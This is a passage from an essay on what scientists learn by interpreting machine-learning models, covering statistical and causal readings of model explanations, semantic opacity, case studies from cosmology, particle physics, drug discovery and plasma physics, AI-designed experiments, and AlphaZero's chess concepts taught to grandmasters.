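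The reasoning is that if an effect disappears when only one condition changes, that condition is part of its cause. This works only if the model is accurate under the changed conditions. Buijsman and Durán describe a network that replaced part of a climate model and failed when sea surfaces were more than 4 degrees warmer than in its training data. The reasoning also requires that no other cause changes along with the one being tested, and researchers can be sure of that only if they already know a good deal about the causes.

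Even then, the random forest identifies a single cause but does not explain why greenhouse gases warm the Earth. Buijsman and Durán point out that a much simpler model, a single differential equation for the Earth's energy balance, gives the same answer about human influence. It is therefore doubtful that the random forest added an explanation. When they surveyed the debate in 2024, they found no example of a causal explanation that clearly came from a machine-learned model.

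### Using a model to answer a question about the data

Freiesleben and colleagues propose starting with a question about the phenomenon and then asking whether a model could help answer it. They rely on the fact that a network trained to minimise squared error approximates the average output for each input. Their procedure has five steps, which I illustrate with an invented example.

Suppose researchers measure the outdoor air temperature $A$, the air pressure $P$ and the boiling temperature of water $Y$. They take half of their measurements at sea level, where water boils at 100 °C, and half on a mountain at 3,000 metres, where it boils at 90 °C. The pressure at each place is constant. The air temperature is 0 °C in half of the measurements and 20 °C in the other half. The mountain accounts for 80 per cent of the measurements at 0 °C and 20 per cent of those at 20 °C. The researchers train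 a network $\hat m(A,P)$ to predict $Y$.

They begin by turning their question into a mathematical one. "How does the boiling temperature vary with the outdoor air temperature?" becomes

$$Q(a)=\mathbb E[Y\mid A=a].$$

Next, they check whether the best possible model, $m$, could answer it. It could, because

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid A=a]=\mathbb E\big[m(A,P)\mid A=a\big].$$

They would need only $m$ and the pressures that occur at each air temperature. A question about why molecules leave the liquid would fail this check, because the answer does not follow from the joint distribution of $A$, $P$ and $Y$.

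The third step is to apply the same calculation to the trained network. Freiesleben and colleagues require the calculation to be continuous, so that a nearly correct network gives a nearly correct answer. The researchers then estimate the answer by averaging the network's outputs over the $n_a$ measurements with air temperature $a$:

$$\hat Q(a)=\frac1{n_a}\sum_{j:\,A_j=a}\hat m(a,P_j).$$

If the network is accurate, this gives $0.8\times90+0.2\times100=92$ °C for cold air and $0.2\times90+0.8\times100=98$ °C for warm air. A graph of these values is called a conditional partial dependence plot.

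Finally, the researchers work out how uncertain the answer is. Part of the error comes from having few measurements. With 100 measurements in cold air, the network's outputs have a standard deviation of 4 °C, so their average has a standard error of $4/\sqrt{100}=0.4$ °C. The rest comes from the difference between the trained network and the best possible one. Suppose the answer varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C when the researchers retrain the network on new samples. If the two errors are independent, the total standard error is $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.3^2}=0.5$ °C, and a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 91 to 93 °C.

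That interval depends on the assumption that networks trained on many different samples equal, on average, the best possible model. Freiesleben and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. If the training method makes every network err in the same direction, retraining will not reveal the error. In Freiesleben and colleagues' example, which relates pupils' mathematics grades to their Portuguese grades, the intervals were narrow for Portuguese grades from 8 to 17 and wide outside that range, where there were few pupils. Most of the uncertainty came from the model.

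In the boiling example, it would be easier to average the measured boiling temperatures directly. A model is more useful when the inputs are plentiful and the outputs are hard to measure. For example, a chemist might have computed descriptors for a million molecules but measured the solubility of only a thousand. A network trained on those thousand can then estimate the solubility of the rest, provided that the rest resemble them.

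*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should treat explanations of the models themselves as statistical estimates too. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analyses of the time found "brain activity" related to the emotions in the photographs, because they tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Explanation methods can similarly give plausible results even for networks with random weights. A search through 22,528 features, the number in the Walrus study by Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, would find about 225 matches by chance at a 1 per cent threshold. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and checking whether the available evidence could single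 out one answer.

### Association and cause

In the invented data, water boils 6 degrees hotter on average when the air outside is warm. This correctly describes an association, but heating the air outside would not make the water boil hotter. The mountain is colder than the coast and has lower air pressure, and only the pressure affects the boiling temperature.

An ordinary partial dependence plot gives a different result, because it averages over all the pressures in the data regardless of the air temperature:

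$$\mathrm{PD}(a)=\mathbb E_P\big[\hat m(a,P)\big].$$

Half of the measurements come from each place, so the value is $0.5\times90+0.5\times100=95$ °C for both cold and warm air. The flat line correctly shows that air temperature has no effect. Freiesleben and colleagues explain that such a plot shows a causal effect if the model is accurate and the other inputs meet the "backdoor criterion". Roughly, the other inputs must block every route by which a common cause could link the input of interest to the output, and the input of interest must not affect any of them. Air pressure meets the criterion in this simplified example.

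The same plot would be misleading about altitude. A model that had learned that only pressure matters would again give a flat line, but carrying a kettle up a mountain lowers the temperature at which its water boils. Altitude acts through pressure, so averaging over all pressures removes the effect the researchers are looking for. The conditional plot, which falls from 100 to 90 °C, would be right here. Researchers cannot tell from the model which plot to trust. They need to know how altitude, pressure and air temperature affect one another.

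They can also find out by experiment, for instance by heating the room or putting the kettle in a pressure chamber. Freiesleben and colleagues add that some methods train a model on data that include such interventions, so that its predictions stay accurate when someone changes the conditions. An explanation of such a model can tell us about causes.

### When the data come from a simulator

If the training data are simulated, the whole procedure measures the simulator's behaviour. In the octane example, even the smallest of the functionals' reported errors would make hexamethylethane 1.4 kilocalories per mole less stable than n-octane, when it is about 4 kilocalories per mole more stable. With enough energies from such a functional, a chemist could estimate the difference as $1.4\pm0.1$ in favour of n-octane. This interval would be correct for the functional but would exclude the true value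 by a wide margin, and more simulations would only make it narrower.

Researchers can set each input of a simulator by hand and keep the others fixed, so they can find out what causes what within the simulator without relying on the backdoor criterion. But they still need evidence that the same causes operate in nature. Beisbart finds the cosmological network useful because the simulations behind it accurately represent the underlying physics. The case is weaker for the CAMELS networks, which failed on galaxies from another program.

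### Semantic opacity

The quantities in the boiling example already have names, but unsupervised models look for patterns in unlabelled data, and scientists then have to work out what the patterns are. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) calls a model semantically opaque if translating its output into scientific concepts requires theoretical assumptions about the same subject the model was supposed to help scientists understand. This problem is most likely in exploratory research, where theory offers little guidance.

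For example, imagine that eighteenth-century chemists had trained such a model on the colour and brittleness of metals as they burned, and that it summarised each experiment in one number, which rose during burning. Many of them believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and would have interpreted the number as the amount of phlogiston lost. Antoine Lavoisier would have interpreted it as the amount of oxygen gained. An attribution might show that the number depends mainly on colour, but this would be compatible with both theories. Choosing between them would require a new experiment on metals rather than a better explanation of the model. Weighing the metal and the air in a sealed vessel, for instance, would show that the metal gains as much weight as the air loses.

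*Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* likewise argues that methods for making models interpretable are not well suited to this problem. *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* also treats semantic opacity as a distinct kind, and holds that what counts as opaque depends on the users and their purposes. Existing concepts were a great help in the work on GraphCast, where MacMillan and Ouellette could recognise a cyclone feature because meteorologists had already mapped cyclones. They would have had no map for an undiscovered process, and might have dismissed the corresponding feature as meaningless.

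Some philosophers argue that machine learning cannot reveal anything very new, because people need existing theory to design and interpret the models. Heather Champion (2025) replies that these arguments set too strict a standard for novelty. Philosophers also disagree about how much theory goes into the models. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, argue that building them mostly does not depend on theories of the subject. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, holds that machine learning always relies on conceptual or theoretical resources. The boiling example suggests that both views are partly right. Fitting the network requires no theory of liquids, but someone had to decide that air pressure was worth measuring.

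### Facts and definitions

Much of the dispute between Sullivan and her critics concerns what to call understanding. Both sides could agree that Deep Patient predicts well and suggests factors that may matter, but does not establish why a patient falls ill. Sullivan counts this as some understanding of disease, while Beisbart would call it objectual understanding at most. More data about Deep Patient would not settle the matter, and Beisbart himself says the answer depends on what people mean by "providing understanding".

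Whether networks represent anything is also a question of definition. Buijsman and Durán write that outside neuroscience, networks contain no explicit representations of physical quantities. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that networks do represent their targets, but as highly idealised models. These views are compatible if, as Freiesleben and colleagues believe, a network can represent a system as a whole without any part of the network standing for a particular quantity.

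Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers can use probes and interventions to find out whether a network that predicts boiling temperatures calculates the air pressure along the way. They could also train networks on wider and wider ranges of cases and check each for a law, to test whether broad success is a sign that a network has captured it. Sullivan's claim that scientists already know enough about their networks is partly factual too. If inspecting models regularly uncovers misleading associations like the one with asthma, and outside checks usually miss them, opacity is a greater obstacle than she suggests.

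The ability to reason with an explanation raises both kinds of question. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports an experiment by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, in which chess grandmasters learned concepts from the chess program AlphaZero by solving puzzles, without verbal explanation. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind the program's moves, but it was hard to judge how completely. The philosopher Alison Hills, on whose work Beisbart draws, holds that people who understand something must be able to explain it in their own words. A grandmaster who reliably found the right move but could not say why it was right would not meet that requirement. Kim's puzzles can measure the skill, but whether the skill alone counts as understanding depends on the definition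 of understanding.

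## What have scientists learned by interpreting models?

Published successes in interpreting models differ in how much they add to scientific knowledge. In a rediscovery, researchers extract something they already knew, as Lemos and colleagues did with the law of gravity. This is a good test of a method but teaches nothing new about gravity. A tested hypothesis is a new claim that has also passed a check independent of the model, like the conjecture about knots that mathematicians later proved. A new law would be a previously unknown general rule that holds far outside the data it came from.

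Rediscoveries are common partly because they are easy to recognise. Wetzel and colleagues distinguish verifying a concept from discovering one, and note that researchers can usually check easily whether a model has learned a concept they already have in mind. Without such a concept, they first have to notice that the model contains something worth naming.

### A formula for the matter around a halo

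In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) first tried to rediscover known force laws. They simulated particles that obey these laws and trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. The network computes a list of numbers, called a "message", for each pair of particles, then adds up the messages sent to each particle to calculate its acceleration. Messages therefore play the same role as forces, but they don't have to equal the forces.

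With 100 numbers per message, the messages bore almost no relation to the true forces. For gravity in two dimensions, a linear fit between them had an R² of 0.004. A penalty that pushed most of the numbers towards zero during training raised the R² to 0.99, which made it possible to search the messages for the force law using symbolic regression. But the penalty did not help for electrically charged particles in two dimensions, where the R² was 0.016 without it and 0.004 with it. Only a network restricted to two numbers per message did well there, with an R² of 0.95.

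Cranmer and colleagues then turned to a problem without a known answer. Dark matter gathers into halos, and they wanted to predict the overdensity at each halo (how much the density of matter there exceeds the average) from the properties of nearby halos. The data came from a simulation of the universe. A formula that a cosmologist might write by hand, based on the halo's own mass and the total mass of its neighbours, had an average error of 0.121. The formula they extracted from the network had an average error of 0.088:

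$$\delta_i=C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i},\qquad e_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,r_{ij})^{C_7}} .$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the overdensity, $M_i$ the halo's mass, $r_{ij}$ the distance to neighbour $j$, and the seven $C$s are fitted constants. Heavier and closer neighbours add more to the sum $e_i$.

For a harder test, they left the halos in the densest regions out of the training data, repeated the whole procedure, and obtained a formula of the same form. The network's average error rose from 0.063 on the training data to 0.142 on the excluded halos. The formula's error rose only from 0.081 to 0.089, so it was more accurate than the network on the excluded halos.

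The formula is still some way from being a law, because Cranmer and colleagues did not derive it from the theory of gravity and the halos in the harder test came from the same simulated universe. Nearby halos can also be part of the matter that the overdensity measures, so one would expect some formula of this general shape.

### The outskirts of dark-matter halos

Astronomers usually use a formula with two parameters to describe how a halo's density falls with distance from its centre. In papers published in 2022 and 2024, Luisa Lucie-Smith and colleagues asked how many numbers such a description needs and what the numbers mean. They trained a network on simulated halos to predict the density at any distance from the centre, but forced all the information through a bottleneck of a few numbers. Two numbers were enough to describe the region inside the halo's conventional edge, but a third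 was needed for the region beyond it.

To interpret these numbers, they compared them with facts about each halo's history that the network had never received. They used mutual information,

$$I(X;Y)=\int p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\,dx\,dy ,$$

which measures how much knowing $X$ helps someone to guess $Y$. Suppose one of the network's numbers is high for half of the halos and low for the rest, and that half of the halos have recently grown fast. If the number is high exactly when the halo has grown fast, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the two are unrelated, it is 0. Unlike an ordinary correlation, mutual information also detects relationships that are not straight lines.

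The network recovered a known connection between a halo's inner profile and its early growth. The new claim was that a single number describes the profile beyond the halo's edge and reflects how fast the halo has recently gained mass. In 2014, Benedikt Diemer and Andrey Kravtsov had already found, by conventional analysis of simulations, that the outer profile depends on a halo's growth rate. Their result makes the claim more credible but less new, since the network mainly added that one number is enough to describe the outer profile.

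Lucie-Smith and colleagues learned something from their network only because they designed it to summarise each halo in a few numbers and then worked out what the numbers meant. Its predictions alone would have been of little use, because anyone with the simulation can calculate a halo's density profile directly.

### A jet measure that physicists had overlooked

Physicists have invented many measures of a jet's structure, but a network trained on detector images can sometimes classify jets slightly better than those measures combined. In 2021, Taylor Faucett, Jesse Thaler and Daniel Whiteson looked for what the measures were missing. Their network distinguished simulated jets produced by W bosons from those produced by ordinary quarks and gluons slightly better than six standard measures together.

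Their method takes pairs of jets, one of each kind, and checks whether two classifiers give the higher score to the same jet. If, for example, the network and the six measures disagree on 5 pairs out of 100, the analyst searches a large catalogue of other measures for the one that most often ranks those 5 pairs as the network does, and adds it to the six. The analyst can repeat this until little disagreement is left. The search found a class of measures that specialists in jet structure had overlooked, and this closed the gap.

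The network's predictions were enough to classify jets, but the translation replaced the network with a few quantities that physicists can define, plot and look for in real collisions. It also led to the hypothesis that the overlooked measures carry useful information about real jets. Simulated jets cannot settle this, because event generators disagree about the details of jet structure.

### A class of antibiotics

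A result in drug research has more direct support from experiments. In work published in 2024, Felix Wong and colleagues measured the effects of about 39,000 compounds on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and on human cells. They trained graph networks on the results and used them to predict the activity and toxicity of about 12 million other compounds. For each compound with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, a search program removed atoms and bonds in many ways to find a small fragment that the networks still predicted to be active. The researchers called this fragment the compound's rationale and treated compounds with the same rationale as a possible new class of antibiotics.

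The researchers then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Active compounds were more common in the classes derived from rationales. One class worked against MRSA, a strain that resists many antibiotics, and reduced MRSA infections in mice. These results hold even if the networks or the rationales were wrong.

It is less clear how much the explanations contributed. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues discovered the antibiotic halicin by ranking compounds with a similar network, without using any explanation, so predictions can be enough to find a new drug. A rationale helps by pointing to a whole class of compounds. Chemists can keep the fragment and vary the rest of the molecule to make it safer or more effective. But the rationale does not show how the compounds kill bacteria. Wong and colleagues needed further experiments for that, which indicated that the compounds disrupt the electrochemical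 gradient across the bacterial membrane.

### Forces between particles in a plasma

One of the best recent cases in physics uses measurements, instead of simulations, of a dusty plasma, which is an ionised gas with small charged particles floating in it. In 2025, Wentao Yu and colleagues at Emory University published an experiment in which they tracked these particles in three dimensions and trained a model to predict their accelerations. They gave the model separate parts for drag, outside forces such as gravity, and the force one particle exerts on another, so they could examine each by itself.

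The design resembles the one Lemos and colleagues used for the solar system, but it does not require the forces between two bodies to be equal and opposite. In a plasma, the surrounding ions also carry momentum, so the forces on the two particles alone need not balance. The trained model showed that a leading particle can attract a trailing one while the trailing particle repels the leading one. Theorists had expected something like this, which a network with Newton's third law built in could not have represented.

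According to the forces in the trained model, a particle's charge is also not proportional to its radius, and the distance over which the force dies away depends on particle size. Both findings contradict common assumptions among theorists. As a check, Yu and colleagues used the model to infer each particle's mass in two independent ways, and the results agreed.

The explanation was essential because nobody needed to predict where these particular particles would go. I would count the findings as tested hypotheses about dusty plasmas. They correct assumptions within an existing theory but are not a new law.

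### Learning with machine learning and learning from it

Gambhir and colleagues write that physicists have learned a significant amount with machine learning, and that this physics "could not have been discovered without ML". They also ask whether physicists have learned anything *from* machine learning, meaning whether explainable AI has explained something new, and for particle physics they answer "not yet". They add that much of the progress in astrophysics and cosmology has also come from more sensitive measurements and tighter limits rather than new patterns or new physics.

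The examples behind the positive half of this verdict differ considerably. Jet tagging at the Large Hadron Collider has improved many measurements, but mainly because the taggers classify jets well. The other examples come from cosmology. One is the work on halo profiles by Lucie-Smith, a lead author of the review. In another, Lucie-Smith and colleagues used a network to predict a halo's final mass from the distribution of matter in the early universe. Cosmologists had long debated whether the final mass depends on the detailed shape of the early clumps or only on their average density at each distance from the centre. Giving the network the detailed shape improved its predictions only slightly. The researchers learned this by comparing networks with different inputs, without needing to know how either worked.

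Michelle Ntampaka and Alexey Vikhlinin's 2022 study of galaxy clusters is a clearer case of interpretation leading to something new. They used a network to estimate how strongly matter clumps together in the universe from simulated catalogues of clusters. By examining which clusters and properties mattered most to the network's estimates, they found a previously undescribed way to calibrate cluster masses, using the height and position of the peak in the mass distribution. Astronomers can now study this method without the network.

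The remaining examples concern weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by the gravity of matter in front of them. In 2020, José Manuel Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues used gradient-based attribution on a network that estimates cosmological quantities from simulated lensing maps. The method attributed the network's estimates mostly to regions with less matter than average when the maps had no noise, but the attributions shifted towards the densest regions when realistic noise was added. This suggests where astronomers might look for additional information, although the usual doubts about attributions apply.

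These are real contributions, but it is hard to show that they required machine learning. Diemer and Kravtsov found part of the connection between halo growth and outer profiles by other means, and a cosmologist could in principle have thought of the new calibration method from a graph of cluster masses. It is safer to say that networks led people to these results sooner. The cosmological examples also rest largely on simulations, so they describe the real universe only as well as the simulations do.

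None of the cases above is a new law, and Gambhir and colleagues give an example of how hard one might be to recognise. Imagine that symbolic regression had been available before the 1920s and had extracted the following formula for gravitational energy:

$$V(r)=-\frac{GMm}{r}+\frac{\alpha}{r^3}.$$

A physicist who believed in Newton's theory could blame the program's measure of simplicity for the extra term, lose trust in the model, or conclude that Newton's theory was incomplete. General relativity does add a term of this form for an orbiting planet. For Mercury, it is only about 25 billionths the size of the Newtonian term, so a program that penalises long formulas would probably omit it unless the data were extremely precise. If the program did include it, the physicist would still need a theory or other observations to distinguish it from an error.

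### Experiments that took months to understand

In all these cases, people could understand the result once someone had extracted it. The physicist Mario Krenn, who has spent about a decade writing programs that design experiments, fears that this will not last. In that field, AI-generated layouts now outperform traditional human designs, according to *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* (Leong, 2026).

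Krenn's program Melvin, published in 2016, combines crystals, mirrors and other optical parts, simulates the result and keeps the arrangements that produce a desired quantum state of light. One of its solutions seemed impossible, and Krenn at first suspected a bug. The arrangement overlapped the paths of photons from different crystals, so nobody could tell which crystal had produced them. Physicists had used a similar trick in 1991. Krenn and colleagues developed the idea into a general way of producing entangled photons, which others can apply without the program.

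In 2025, Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published computer-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors. In simulations, the designs let a detector observe events in a volume of the universe up to 50 times larger. One proposal from this line of work sent light around an additional three-kilometre ring before it reached the detector. Adhikari's team took months to work out that the ring probably reduced quantum noise, using a method that Russian theorists had suggested decades earlier but nobody had tried.

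The program specifies every mirror and laser in these designs, and the laws of optics in the simulation are well known, so the designs are not opaque in the way a neural network is. But physicists did not understand why the arrangements worked, much as Hoffmann and Malrieu's chemist can have an accurate energy and no explanation for it.

In 2022, Krenn and colleagues proposed an account of scientific understanding that builds on a criterion by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Under this criterion, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without an exact calculation. This is close to Hoffmann's requirement that a chemist be able to predict a calculation's result qualitatively. Krenn and colleagues think AI can help people reach such understanding by acting as a "computational microscope" that reveals what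 experiments cannot, or as a source of surprising ideas for people to generalise, as Melvin was.

They also consider whether an AI system could understand something and pass it on. In their proposed test, a teacher, who may be a person or a machine, explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions the two separately. The teacher passes if the referee can find no difference in quality between their explanations across a range of contexts. In 2022 they knew of no machine that had passed.

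Newsroom America reports that Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics, probably soon, that physicists can no longer understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. But Krenn also thinks that new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

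Language models are making the question more pressing. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test by the theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague. They collected problems that other physicists had solved but never published, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day. In September 2026, preliminary results showed that leading models could solve about 60 per cent of them. By the time the full set was ready, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90 per cent. The test suggests that physicists may soon receive correct results faster than they can study them. It cannot show whether some solutions are beyond human understanding, because people had already solved all of the problems.

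Computer-designed experiments give some reason for optimism, because solutions that looked incomprehensible turned out to rest on ideas people could understand. However, researchers are more likely to write about designs they eventually understood than about ones they gave up on.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Been Kim's experiment with chess grandmasters is one of the few direct attempts to teach people what a machine has learned. It used AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players might lack.

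When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a line that it rejected. They then searched for a direction $v$ in the network's internal activity that separates the two:

$$\min\|v\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every step } t .$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activity at step $t$ in the preferred and rejected lines. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of $v$ sets most of its components to zero, which keeps the concept simple. In tests on known chess themes, shifting the activity along a theme's vector could help AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, so such vectors can affect its play.

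The researchers kept only directions that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They also required that another AI system could learn the concept from examples. They then turned positions that illustrated each concept into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. The players solved a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and then solved new ones on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

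| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages imply 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 afterwards. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, provoking the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the good square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's position, which let White sacrifice the queen in one of the later variations. The grandmaster called the move "clever" after seeing the calculations. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two of four new ones later. Strong players know this way of provoking a pawn, but Schut and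 colleagues think the planned queen sacrifice was new. They also think AlphaZero follows the usual principles less closely when it combines known ideas.

Other concepts did not carry over to new puzzles. For one concept, which involved giving up material to gain space, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another, which counted as a mistake. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players had learned the concept but fell back on more familiar strategies.

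The scores are encouraging but do not show exactly what the players learned. The new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones, and the study had no comparison group. The players may also have learned something more general, such as that AlphaZero's answer is often a quiet move a person would not consider. Researchers could check this by having other grandmasters study AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts before taking the same final test.

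Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be dissatisfied if they could not explain their methods to colleagues. A reliable simulator might offer similar practice. A physicist could guess how moving one mirror in a computer-designed detector would change its sensitivity, check the guess in simulation, and practise with other mirrors until the guesses were usually right. The physicist would then meet Hoffmann's definition of understanding, but might still be unable to tell a colleague why the design works.
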